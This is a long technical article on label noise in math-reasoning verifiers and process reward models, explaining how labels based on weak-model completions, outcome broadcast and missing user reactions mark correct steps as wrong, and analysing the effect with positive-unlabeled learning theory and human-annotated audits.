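# Treating weak-model outputs as negatives and the label noise it creates in verifiers

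## Verifiers and where their negative labels come from

A verifier is a model that scores whether an answer, or a single step of reasoning, is correct. Developers of language models use verifiers to pick out good solutions when a model can write many candidates with little compute. Mathematics is the best-studied case. A verifier learns from examples marked right or wrong. Examples marked right usually have some evidence behind them, such as a final answer that matches the answer key. Examples marked wrong often have much less. They may be marked wrong because a weak model could not finish the solution, a weaker model wrote it, or nobody said it was good. Some of these examples are in fact correct, and training on them can teach the verifier to score correct work too low. Machine-learning researchers call such labeling errors label noise.

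"Reward model" is a near-synonym for "verifier". Wu (2025) notes in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* that a reward model may also be called a verifier or evaluator. It helps to reserve "reward model" for a verifier whose score is used to train another model, although "outcome reward model" and "process reward model" are standard terms whatever the use.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, an early example from OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a language model on GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from it. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to a new problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score,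 a procedure now called best-of-N. With the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter model using this method slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 and then began to fall, apparently because sampling more solutions also turns up more wrong ones that fool the verifier.

Their verifier was an outcome reward model (ORM), which scores a whole answer, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two. To provide training labels for the PRM, human annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect.

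Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires combining the step scores into a single number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplies them, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) takes the lowest. With either method, one unfairly low score can make a good solution rank poorly. Ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.60, but if one of the ten drops to 0.1, the product is about 0.06.

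The other main use of the scores is reinforcement learning. The policy, the model being trained, writes solutions, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Math-Shepherd* reports both uses. Rewarding Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after each step raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, and using a verifier to choose among 256 of its answers raised accuracy further to 89.1%.

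### What a label of 0 does in training

The usual training objective is binary cross-entropy. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give it for a single step in essentially this form:

L = −[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

Here y is the label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and r is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. An ORM uses the same expression with one label per solution. When y is 0, the first term vanishes and the loss is −log(1 − r). With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.30 for a score of 0.9 and 0.11 for a score of 0.1, so training pushes the score down, most strongly where the score was highest.

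The loss formula treats a 0 the same way whether someone found a mistake in the output or no one has shown the output to be right. Changing the loss to squared error does not help by itself, since the target is still 0. Cobbe and colleagues trained with squared error and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

### Labels from people, and their price

PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released with their paper, is the standard source of negative labels that a person has checked. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. A negative label therefore means that a person read the step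 and judged it incorrect or unreasonable. Annotators also make mistakes, and to qualify they had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening problems.

Such labels are slow and expensive to collect. Uesato and colleagues ended up with 1,560 annotated solutions after discarding about a fifth of their data, some of it from annotators who agreed too little with their peers. Lightman and colleagues could not afford to repeat their data collection under different conditions, so they used a large PRM in place of annotators for their controlled comparisons. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, say that "prohibitive cost" drives researchers to automated labels. Using automated labels, Wang and colleagues labeled the steps of roughly 440,000 solutions without annotators, almost six times as many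 as PRM800K contains.

### Four ways to get a 0 without a mistake

A sensible first step in solving 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 is to expand the bracket, which gives 3x − 6 = 2x + 5. This step is correct, and the solution is x = 11. Each of the common low-effort labeling rules can still label the step 0, meaning incorrect.

Suppose a model expands the bracket and then makes a sign error, writing x = 5 − 6 = −1. The final answer is wrong, so the solution is labeled 0, and in many set-ups every part of the solution gets the same label. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues had a label after each step, which always recorded whether the final answer was correct. Lightman and colleagues gave every token (a word or part of a word) in a solution the same target. *SPRM* (2026), a paper on dividing credit among steps, calls this practice "outcome broadcast" and lists it among the labeling methods used for its comparison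 models.

PRM800K gives a rough idea of how many correct steps this rule can mislabel. Only 14.2% of its solutions end correctly, yet 73.1% of its steps are correct. If right and wrong solutions had equally many labeled steps, broadcasting the outcome would put a 0 on about 86% of all steps, and some two thirds of those zeros would land on correct ones. The figure is high partly because Lightman and colleagues sought out convincing solutions with wrong answers. An ORM's score partway through a solution can also be read as a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct, and 0 is a fair label for that forecast. It is misleading when someone treats the forecast as a judgment of whether the step is correct.

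Suppose the solution is cut off after the expansion and given to a completer, a model that continues a partial solution to the end. In *Math-Shepherd*, the completer was LLemma-7B, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, which made eight attempts from each step. The step counted as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. If the completer drops the minus sign in all eight attempts, the expansion is labeled 0 even though it is correct. Wang and colleagues concede that their definition of a good step introduces some noise. Zhang and colleagues, on Alibaba's Qwen team, are more critical and say that a completer can fail from correct steps and succeed from incorrect ones.

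When there is no answer key, some developers label answers by who wrote them. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to tell expert answers from the policy's. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) fits a similar classifier on features of expert and policy responses, and uses its score for best-of-N or reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, this rule labels the textbook solution to the equation 1 and the policy's solution 0, even if the policy expands the bracket correctly and gets x = 11. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this simple split teaches the critic to recognize style instead of good reasoning, and labels policy answers that agree with the expert's as positive.

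The last rule labels a response 0 when the user doesn't react to it, so a correct answer gets a 0 if a student reads it and closes the window. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, labelling a response 1 if it received one and 0 otherwise. Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of messages. The team raised the share of positives in the training data to 10%, but most of the remaining 90% presumably came from users who had not bothered to react. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests, but it was a less reliable judge of quality. Han and colleagues report that it sometimes penalizes valid refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal even when it is the right response.

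A negative label can also come from a program failing to confirm a step. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates steps into Lean, a formal language for computer-checked proofs, and labels each step by whether its translation passes. In one example, a step uses the true fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. The translation named the relevant library lemma in a form that the installed version of the library did not accept, so the check failed and the pipeline classified the step as a misapplied theorem.

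### Wrong labels and wrong verdicts

A false-negative label marks correct work as wrong. The zeros on the expanded bracket are all false negatives if they are read as labels for that step. Outcome checking also produces false-positive labels, which mark wrong work as correct. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and still get a 1.

A wrongful rejection, unlike a false-negative label, happens after training, when the finished verifier rejects correct work. Cobbe and colleagues show a correct solution that their 175-billion-parameter verifier scored low, and suggest that the error arose because the problem text contained both "4 times" and "4 potatoes". No one has traced that failure to a bad label. Bad labels can also fail to produce wrongful rejections. Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM with every step labeled with the final outcome,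 and found that its predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on. They warn that this may be peculiar to GSM8K. Still, a count of false-negative labels is not enough to predict how many wrongful rejections will follow.

Much of the literature uses "false negative" both for wrongful rejections and for wrong negative labels in training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) uses the first sense, defining a false negative as a verifier's rejection of a correct response. *TinyV* (2025) uses the term for the errors of a rule-based answer checker, a program that compares a model's final answer with the key. Of 226,000 seemingly incorrect responses, 87,000 (38.5%) were correct answers that the checker had failed to recognize, often because the answer or the key contained ordinary words. These wrongful rejections become false-negative labels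 when someone trains a new verifier on the checker's output, which is one way that one verifier's errors can pass to another.

### Measuring wrongful rejection: ProcessBench

Testing whether a PRM rejects correct work requires solutions that people have checked step by step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supplies 3,400 of them, generated by twelve open models on problems from GSM8K, MATH and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training looked for the earliest error in each solution. Three annotators read each one at first, and the team added more, up to five in total, until three agreed. The team dropped about 30% of the solutions it had collected because three annotators never agreed on them.

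Among annotated solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH were false positives that contained a wrong step. A correct answer is therefore much weaker evidence of correct reasoning on hard problems.

A verifier faces the annotators' task: name the first wrong step, or declare the solution free of errors. PRMs output scores, so the tester needs a cutoff. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the location of the error. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the right step, and b the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. The headline score is the harmonic mean of the two:

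F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that rejects everything has b = 0, and one that passes everything has a = 0, so both score zero, however many errors the first one finds. An ordinary average could give either one up to half the maximum score.

Some apparent wrongful rejections on ProcessBench may come from differences in labeling conventions. *LeanPRM* labels a step as wrong when it lacks justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. A verifier that learned the stricter rule will flag true but unjustified steps too early. *LeanPRM* suggests that this accounts for most of its shortfall on the benchmark, but does not test the explanation directly.

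F1 is also a poor guide to whether a verifier tends to accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. Zhang and colleagues trained two PRMs on completer-based labels, one on the *Math-Shepherd* data and one on a larger set of their own. On the OlympiadBench problems, the first passed 93.8% of the correct solutions and located 7.4% of the errors, for an F1 of 13.7. The second had a higher F1, 19.4, because it located 12.7% of the errors, but it passed only 41.3% of the correct solutions.

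## What changes when unconfirmed examples are counted as wrong

Most of the labeling rules described so far give a 1 only to work that something has confirmed. Suppose 600 of 1,000 solution steps are correct, and the rule confirms 70% of those and none of the wrong steps. Then 420 steps get a 1 and 580 get a 0. The zeros include 180 correct steps, so 31% of the negatives are mislabeled even though every positive is right.

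Naive labeling means training on all 580 as if they were wrong. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of training without confirmed negatives, Bekker and Davis (2020) say that this assumption obviously does not hold. Naive labeling remains popular because it lets people use standard training methods.

The share of negatives that are actually correct depends on the class prior α, which is the share of all examples that are correct, and the labeling rate c, which is the probability that the rule confirms a correct example. This share is α(1 − c) / (1 − αc). With c at 0.7, it is 3% when a tenth of the examples are correct and 73% when nine tenths are. So if the models that write the solutions improve and the labeling rate stays the same, a larger share of the negatives will be mislabeled.

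### What the verifier learns

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, set out the standard analysis, which gives each example two labels. Let x be the example, such as a problem together with a solution up to some step. The true label y is 1 if the step is correct. The observed label s is 1 if the rule confirmed it. A step can get s = 1 in two ways: it is correct and the rule confirms it, or it is wrong and the rule confirms it by mistake. If the rule never confirms a wrong example, only correct steps can get a 1. The probability of a 1 is then the chance that the step is correct, multiplied by the chance that the rule confirms a correct step of that kind. This chance of confirmation is the labeling rate, written c(x) because it may depend on the example. In symbols,

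P(s=1 | x) = c(x) · P(y=1 | x)

P(y=1 | x) is the fraction of correct steps among those the verifier cannot distinguish from x. If 60% of them are correct, P(y=1 | x) is 0.6, even though each step is either right or wrong.

The verifier is trained only on s, which is 1 for confirmed steps and 0 for all others. Suppose a share q of a group of similar-looking steps has s = 1, and the verifier gives them all the score r. Their average cross-entropy loss is −[q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r)], which is lowest when r equals q. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score therefore approaches c(x) · P(y=1 | x), where c(x) is the probability that a correct step is confirmed, but the user wants P(y=1 | x), the probability that the step is correct.

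### When every correct example has the same chance of confirmation

The simplest case is a labeling rate that is the same for every correct example. Elkan and Noto named this assumption "selected completely at random", or SCAR. They were working with biological databases that list proteins with a given function and contain no examples of proteins without it. Under SCAR, dividing the learned score by c recovers the probability that the example is correct:

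P(y=1 | x) = P(s=1 | x) / c

Dividing by a constant does not change the order of the scores. An outcome reward model trained on such labels would, in the ideal case, pick the same answer in best-of-N as one trained on the true labels. (Multiplying step scores is less forgiving, because every additional step brings in another factor of c.)

The scores are too low. With c at 0.7, a step that is certainly correct scores 0.7, and a step with a 60% chance of being correct scores 0.42. The cut-off between "probably right" and "probably wrong" moves from 0.5 to c/2, here 0.35. Keeping the cut-off at 0.5 means rejecting any step with less than a 71% chance of being correct. If c is below 0.5, no step can reach 0.5, so the verifier rejects everything.

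In a small demonstration, Elkan and Noto generated 500 positive and 1,000 negative points and kept the labels of only 20% of the positives. They trained one classifier on the full labels and another to separate the labeled positives from everything else. After they rescaled the second classifier's scores, its boundary agreed closely with the first one's wherever both kinds of points were common. Their estimate of c, the fraction of positives that kept their labels, was 0.193 from the data, against a true value of 0.2.

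Under SCAR, however, the false-negative labels are concentrated among the steps that look most likely to be correct, which are also the steps where a 0 lowers the score most. The formula for the share of correct work among the negatives also applies within each group of similar-looking steps, with P(y=1 | x) in place of α. At a labeling rate of 0.7, 73% of the zeros are mistaken among steps that look 90% likely to be correct, compared with 3% among steps that look 10% likely.

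### When the chance of confirmation varies

Now take two steps with different labeling rates:

| | Chance of being correct | Labeling rate | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy step | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Hard step | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

The hard step is 1.5 times as likely to be correct as the easy one, yet it scores half as much because its labeling rate is one third of the easy step's. The ranking reverses whenever the ratio of the labeling rates is larger than the ratio of the chances of being correct. Smaller differences in the labeling rate distort the scores without changing the ranking.

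Moving the cut-off doesn't fix this. A cut-off of 0.27, low enough to pass the hard step, also passes any easy step with a 30% chance of being correct. The right cut-off is still half the labeling rate, but that is now 0.45 for the easy step and 0.15 for the hard one, so setting it requires knowing which labeling rate applies.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, call this situation "selected at random", or SAR. The name is confusing because the labeling rate depends on the example's features. Their example is a medical record, which lists a disease only if the patient went to a doctor. That depends on the severity of the symptoms and the patient's social and economic position. They say that real data often violate SCAR because the confirmed positives were easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

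Bekker and Davis show that a varying labeling rate preserves the ranking if the rate rises with the probability of being correct, so that the most clearly correct examples are also the most likely to receive a 1. Whether a verifier's ranking can be trusted therefore depends partly on whether the labeling rule favors clearly correct examples or others, such as those that are easy to finish.

### Why a weak model confirms hard work less often

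A completer tries to finish the problem from a given step rather than checking the step itself, so its success depends largely on how much difficult work is left. If the step correctly expands a bracket, a small model will usually finish a school exercise from there but may never finish an olympiad problem. The labeling rate can therefore be very low for a step that is clearly right, which breaks the condition under which the ranking is preserved.

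The size of the effect follows from the usual rule, which labels a step 1 if at least one of k completions succeeds. If each completion succeeds with probability r, the step is labeled 1 with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models the labels this way and notes that this probability strictly increases with r. With eight completions, a completer that succeeds 25% of the time from the easy step and 4.4% of the time from the hard step gives the labeling rates in the table, 0.9 and 0.3. Gaps in r of that size between easy and hard problems are plausible.

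Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, looked for this pattern directly. They had four open models act as completers on the human-annotated solutions in ProcessBench, with eight completions per step. They also sampled 16 answers per question from each completer to see how often it could solve the question unaided. The completers' labels sometimes put the first error too early, giving a correct step a 0, and this happened mostly on questions that the completer seldom solved. This is good evidence against SCAR for completer-based labels, because the labels were compared with human judgments of the same steps.

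A verifier trained on such labels shows a matching pattern, although the evidence is weaker. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, trained a PRM on completer-based labels and tested it on ProcessBench. It passed 92.7% of the fully correct solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K but only 54.6% of those to much harder problems from Omni-MATH. A PRM from the Qwen team, trained on completer labels that had been filtered with a second model, passed 96.4% and 83.0%. The Qwen PRM also had over ten times as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. Solutions to harder problems may also be harder to judge, which would explain why both PRMs did worse on them.

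Unusual methods are probably affected in the same way, since a completer has to continue an approach that it would rarely use itself. Ding and colleagues sorted their cases by question difficulty, so their result does not test this. The difference between hard problems and unusual methods matters for best-of-N, which compares answers to the same problem. If the labeling rate varied only from problem to problem, an ideal verifier would still rank each problem's candidates correctly, but a real one is not guaranteed to. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022), which studies the ranking of documents for search queries, points out that noise that varies from query to query can make training favor the worse of two scoring functions.

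Factors other than difficulty can also lower the labeling rate. For the rule-based answer checkers that *TinyV* examined, the rate depends on how an answer is phrased. For the chatbot reward model trained on heart reactions, the labeling rate for valid refusals is close to zero, so their learned score is also close to zero, however good they are.

So far the calculations have assumed that the rule never confirms a wrong example. Completers sometimes do, by correcting an earlier mistake on the way to the right answer. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general formula. With b(x) for the probability that the rule confirms a wrong example, it reads

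P(s=1 | x) = c(x) · P(y=1 | x) + b(x) · P(y=0 | x)

The extra term makes reversals easier to produce. If b(x) is zero, a verifier that perfectly separates right from wrong would still rank every correct step above every wrong one, because wrong steps would score 0. If b(x) is 0.5 on easy problems and c(x) is 0.3 on hard ones, even that verifier would learn to score a wrong step on an easy problem above a correct step on a hard one. Ding and colleagues found that for the stronger Qwen completer, labels that put the first error too late clustered on questions the completer usually solved. For a Llama completer, they were spread more evenly.

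### Random, one-sided and example-dependent noise

Training can average out some kinds of label noise. In random label noise, every label has the same probability ρ of flipping, regardless of the example or its true label. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why such noise is comparatively harmless. A classifier with true error rate e disagrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. If ρ is below one half, the classifier with the fewest true errors also has the fewest expected disagreements, and training can find it with enough data.

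Naive labeling produces one-sided noise because it turns some ones into zeros but never zeros into ones. Random noise pulls every score toward 0.5 from both sides, so 0.5 remains the right cut-off, whereas one-sided noise pulls every score toward 0. The table compares the cases, where p is the probability that the example is correct and ρ is below one half throughout.

| Noise | Learned score | Order of scores | Right cut-off |
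|---|---|---|---|
| Any label flips, same rate for all | (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ | Unchanged | 0.5 |
| Any label flips, rate depends on the example | (1 − 2ρ(x))p + ρ(x) | Can reverse | 0.5 |
| Only correct examples lose their label, same rate for all (SCAR) | c · p | Unchanged | c/2 |
| Only correct examples lose their label, rate depends on the example (SAR) | c(x) · p | Can reverse | c(x)/2, different for each example |

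The second row comes from a result of Menon and colleagues. If the flipping rate depends on the example but not on its true label, the noise doesn't move any example's score across 0.5. A step with a 90% chance of being correct and a flipping rate of 0.4 scores 0.58, while one with a 70% chance and a flipping rate of 0.1 scores 0.66. The scores rank the two steps in the wrong order, but a user who accepts everything above 0.5 still makes the right decision about both. In the last row, which includes weak-model labeling, there is no guarantee that scores keep the right order or stay on the right side of 0.5.

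The terms for label selection and label noise are easy to confuse because they use "at random" differently. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses the common definitions, in which noise is "completely at random" if it depends on nothing, "at random" if it depends only on the true label, and "not at random" if it depends on the example as well. Under these definitions, labels that are "selected completely at random" have noise that is only "at random", and labels that are "selected at random" have noise that is "not at random". The paper suggests that random human errors are probably easy to fix and that errors on examples people find hard to classify are harder to fix.

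### Why more data does not help

Of 1,000 steps like the hard step in the first table, on average 270 are labeled 1 and 730 are labeled 0, so the loss is lowest at a score of 0.27. With a million such steps, the counts are about 270,000 and 730,000, and the minimum stays at 0.27. More data only brings the verifier's score closer to this wrong value.

Coudray, Keribin and colleagues make the same point in general terms in *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022). As the training set grows, the naive classifier approaches the best possible predictor of s, which usually differs from the best predictor of y. The two agree at a cut-off of 0.5 if c(x) is at least 1 / (2 · P(y=1 | x)) for every example that is more likely right than wrong. An example with a 90% chance of being correct needs a labeling rate of at least 0.56, and one with a 60% chance needs at least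 0.83. Coudray and colleagues consider this condition restrictive because hard-to-classify positives need high labeling rates but tend to have low ones.

Collecting more completions per step does change the labels. Going from eight to 32 completions would raise the hard step's labeling rate from 0.3 to 0.76 and the easy step's to almost 1. It would also give each wrong step more chances to be labeled correct because a completer fixed the mistake.

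No analysis of these labels can separate a step's chance of being correct from its labeling rate without further assumptions. A score of 0.27 fits a step with a 90% chance of being correct and a labeling rate of 0.3 as well as it fits a step with a 30% chance and a labeling rate of 0.9. Bekker and colleagues state that if any example can have any labeling rate, it is impossible to tell from the data whether an example went unconfirmed because its labeling rate was low or because it was probably wrong. Methods for this setting therefore have to estimate or restrict the labeling rates, as *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* observes.

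Violations of SCAR can sometimes be detected. Under SCAR, the confirmed positives look like a random sample of all positives, and *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) tests this by comparing the two groups. Since nobody knows the full set of positives, the test approximates it with the confirmed ones plus the unlabeled examples that a naive classifier scores highest, and it needs the class prior to decide how many to include. The test detected various departures from SCAR in the paper's experiments. For verifiers, though, the approximation is a weakness, because a labeling rate that varies strongly can distort the classifier's ranking. Having people check a sample of steps from easy and hard problems would be more direct.

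### Why a test set labeled by the same rule hides the problem

Developers normally hold back part of their labeled data to test the finished model. If the same rule labeled that part, a verifier scores higher on the test by reproducing the rule's mistakes. For example, suppose a test set contains 500 copies of the easy step and 500 of the hard one. Of the easy steps, 300 are correct and 270 are labeled 1, while 450 of the hard steps are correct but only 135 are labeled 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, a naively trained verifier passes all the easy steps and rejects all the hard ones. A verifier that had learned the true probabilities, 0.6 and 0.9, would pass everything.

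| | Agreement with the rule's labels | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Naively trained verifier | 63.5% | 35% |
| Verifier with the true probabilities | 40.5% | 75% |

A developer who had only the rule's labels would choose the first verifier, which is wrong about almost two thirds of the steps.

Even under SCAR, the usual measures can be wrong when computed from these labels. In the opening count, a perfect verifier would pass the 600 correct steps, but only 420 of those are labeled 1. Its measured precision, the share of passed steps that are labeled correct, would be 70% instead of 100%. Bekker and Davis note that recall, the share of correct steps that the verifier passes, is easier to measure under SCAR because the confirmed steps are a fair sample of the correct ones. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) shows how to correct the other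 common measures when the class prior is known.

When the labeling rate varies, recall measured on confirmed steps is also misleading. In the test set of easy and hard steps, the naive verifier passes 270 of the 405 confirmed steps, a recall of 67%, but only 300 of the 750 correct ones, a recall of 40%. The confirmed steps are mostly easy, so they provide little evidence of how the verifier handles correct work on hard problems.

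## Step labels based on whether a weak model can finish the solution

Completer-based labels are the best-documented case of these problems, because several research groups have compared them with human judgments of the same steps. The comparisons found that some correct steps were labeled 0 and some wrong steps were labeled 1.

### How Monte Carlo labeling works

Researchers call the method Monte Carlo labeling because it estimates a probability by random sampling. The completer writes k endings from each step, and a program counts how many reach the known answer. The completer-based labels discussed so far are hard labels, which are 1 if at least one ending succeeds and 0 otherwise. A soft label is the share of endings that succeed.

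Most later work follows the method in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). Wang and colleagues took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing on from it. They defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. They chose hard (binary) labels for convenience, since a language model can learn them by predicting one of two special tokens.

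With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution takes 80 completions, so developers look for ways to reduce the work. Ding and colleagues stop labeling a solution at its first 0. Zhang and colleagues delete every step after the first 0, reasoning that the validity of later steps no longer matters after an error. If that first 0 is a mistake, the verifier also isn't trained on the correct steps that follow it.

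### A step's correctness and a model's chance of success

A step's correctness is fixed, but the chance of reaching the right answer from it depends on which model completes the solution. For example, a first step that only restates the problem contains no error, yet the model's chance of success from there is roughly its chance of solving the problem from scratch. If the model solves such problems one time in 20, the restatement gets a soft label of about 0.05.

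In reinforcement learning, the standard term for this chance of success is "value". In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish verifiers that judge whether a step is correct from "value-based" verifiers, which predict how often a model will succeed after it. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction and argue that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels is really a value model. Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, add that labels tied to one model's abilities are unreliable for judging steps written by other models.

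A program that searches for a solution by extending several partial ones needs to know which of them is most likely to succeed, and Zhang and colleagues consider value models particularly suitable for this. Using a value model's forecast to decide whether a step is wrong, however, causes problems.

The distinction also determines what counts as an error in a soft label. Sun and colleagues show that the success share over k completions is an unbiased estimate of r, the completer's chance of success, with variance r(1 − r)/k. For r = 0.2 and k = 8, the standard deviation is 0.14, so a second run could easily give a different label. They reduce this variation by combining the estimates for neighboring steps, which helps about as much as 25% more completions would. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) addresses the same problem by treating the label as a count, such as two successes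 in eight attempts, instead of taking 0.25 as the exact target. Both methods estimate r better, but even a perfect estimate would give a correct step with r = 0.2 a label of 0.2, when a verifier of correctness should learn 1.

### Error rates of hard labels

The formula in the previous section gives (1 − r)^k as the probability that all k completions from a step fail. For a correct step, this is the false-negative rate of hard labels. With eight completions, the rate is 66% when the completer succeeds 5% of the time and 17% when it succeeds 20% of the time.

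These rates are per step, so the chance of at least one false 0 grows with the number of correct steps in a solution. If r stayed at 0.2 through ten correct steps, that chance would be 84%. In practice r tends to rise as less work remains, so the early steps of a hard problem are the most likely to get a false 0.

The same formula also gives the rate of the opposite error, in which a wrong step is labeled correct. Xie and colleagues show an attempt to find the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. It correctly reaches 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A completer that continues from this step can still reach the right answer if it goes back and corrects the mistake. If each completion has a 2% chance of doing so, the step gets a false positive label 15% of the time with eight completions and 73% of the time with 64.

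| Completions per step | Correct step, completer succeeds 5% of the time: chance of a 0 | Correct step, completer succeeds 20% of the time: chance of a 0 | Wrong step, completer repairs it 2% of the time: chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 41% | 8% |
| 8 | 66% | 17% | 15% |
| 16 | 44% | 3% | 28% |
| 64 | 4% | Below 0.1% | 73% |

Sampling more completions reduces false negatives but adds false positives. With enough completions, every step from which the completer has any chance of reaching the answer is labeled 1.

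Requiring two successes in eight attempts, rather than one, before calling a step correct cuts the false-positive rate for the wrong step in the table from 15% to 1%. But it raises the false-negative rate from 17% to 50% for a correct step with r = 0.2, and from 66% to 94% for one with r = 0.05. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one eighth to seven eighths on three million examples. Their verifiers got worse at both choosing answers and locating errors as the threshold rose, so they recommend calling a step correct after a single success.

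If the completer succeeds 5% of the time from a correct step and repairs a wrong step 5% of the time, both steps produce the same distribution of success counts. No threshold or number of completions can distinguish them.

Some large datasets contain very few steps labeled 0. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* examines one with 3.17 million labeled steps from problems that involve images. A step is labeled 1 if at least one of 16 completions from it succeeds, and only 3.57% of the steps are labeled 0. The completions succeeded 86% of the time on average, so many of the problems may have been easy, and the small share of zeros does not prove that many of the ones are false.

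The same paper offers indirect evidence of false positives. It compares verifiers trained on different quarters of the data. One quarter had the solutions with the lowest success shares, and another favored solutions with both zeros and ones. The two had similar shares of zeros (12.6% and 11.0%), but the mixed quarter had a higher average success share and gave the better verifier. The paper explains that many ones in the low-success quarter rest on a few lucky or repaired completions. However, the low-success quarter probably also has harder problems and more false zeros, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. The low-success quarter still gave a better verifier than a random quarter with 3.6% zeros.

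### Comparing the labels with human judgments

In an early check, Wang and colleagues hand-labeled 160 steps from the GSM8K training set. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell when they sampled more completions per step, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels with more sampling, but verifiers trained on soft and hard labels performed about the same.

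The 86% probably overstates how reliable Monte Carlo labels are in general. GSM8K is easy, and the completer was ten times the size of the one that labeled the *Math-Shepherd* training data. The larger completer had also been trained on a dataset derived from the GSM8K training problems. When Wang and colleagues trained a completer without the questions behind the 160 steps, its labels were much further from the human ones. They conclude that a completer should be trained on the questions beforehand, which is not possible when the problems are new.

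The audit by Ding and colleagues covers all 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench. They used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion to generate completions. For each solution, they compared the first step from which all completions failed with the first error that human annotators marked.

They use "self-confidence" to mean the completer's success rate when it attempts a question from scratch. The name is misleading because the rate measures how often the model's answers match the answer key, not how sure the model is.

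The prematurely flagged errors described in the previous section cluster where self-confidence is low. Ding and colleagues also found that solutions the completer passed as error-free were much less likely to contain an error on questions with a self-confidence of at least 0.75. When the completer detected an error on these questions, it often did so slightly late, and large delays were rarer than small ones. This is consistent with a completer that can repair one mistake but fails once more have accumulated.

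Ding and colleagues report that ordinary Monte Carlo labels on ProcessBench have a noise ratio of 56.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 51.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The ratio is presumably the share of solutions whose first error is labeled in the wrong place. One mislabeled step can put a whole solution in this category, so these figures are not comparable with the 86% of steps in *Math-Shepherd*. ProcessBench problems are also harder than those in many training sets.

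The two ratios are close even though the Qwen model is the more capable completer. Ding and colleagues argue that a completer's ability should match the difficulty of the problem. A strong model can solve a very easy problem from almost any step, right or wrong, and a weak model fails on a very hard problem from every step, so in both cases the label carries little information about the step. They therefore use self-confidence to select questions and rescale labels, which a later section covers.

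Xie and colleagues (January 2026) measured agreement on individual steps. They compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with the human labels in a test portion of PRM800K:

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 |
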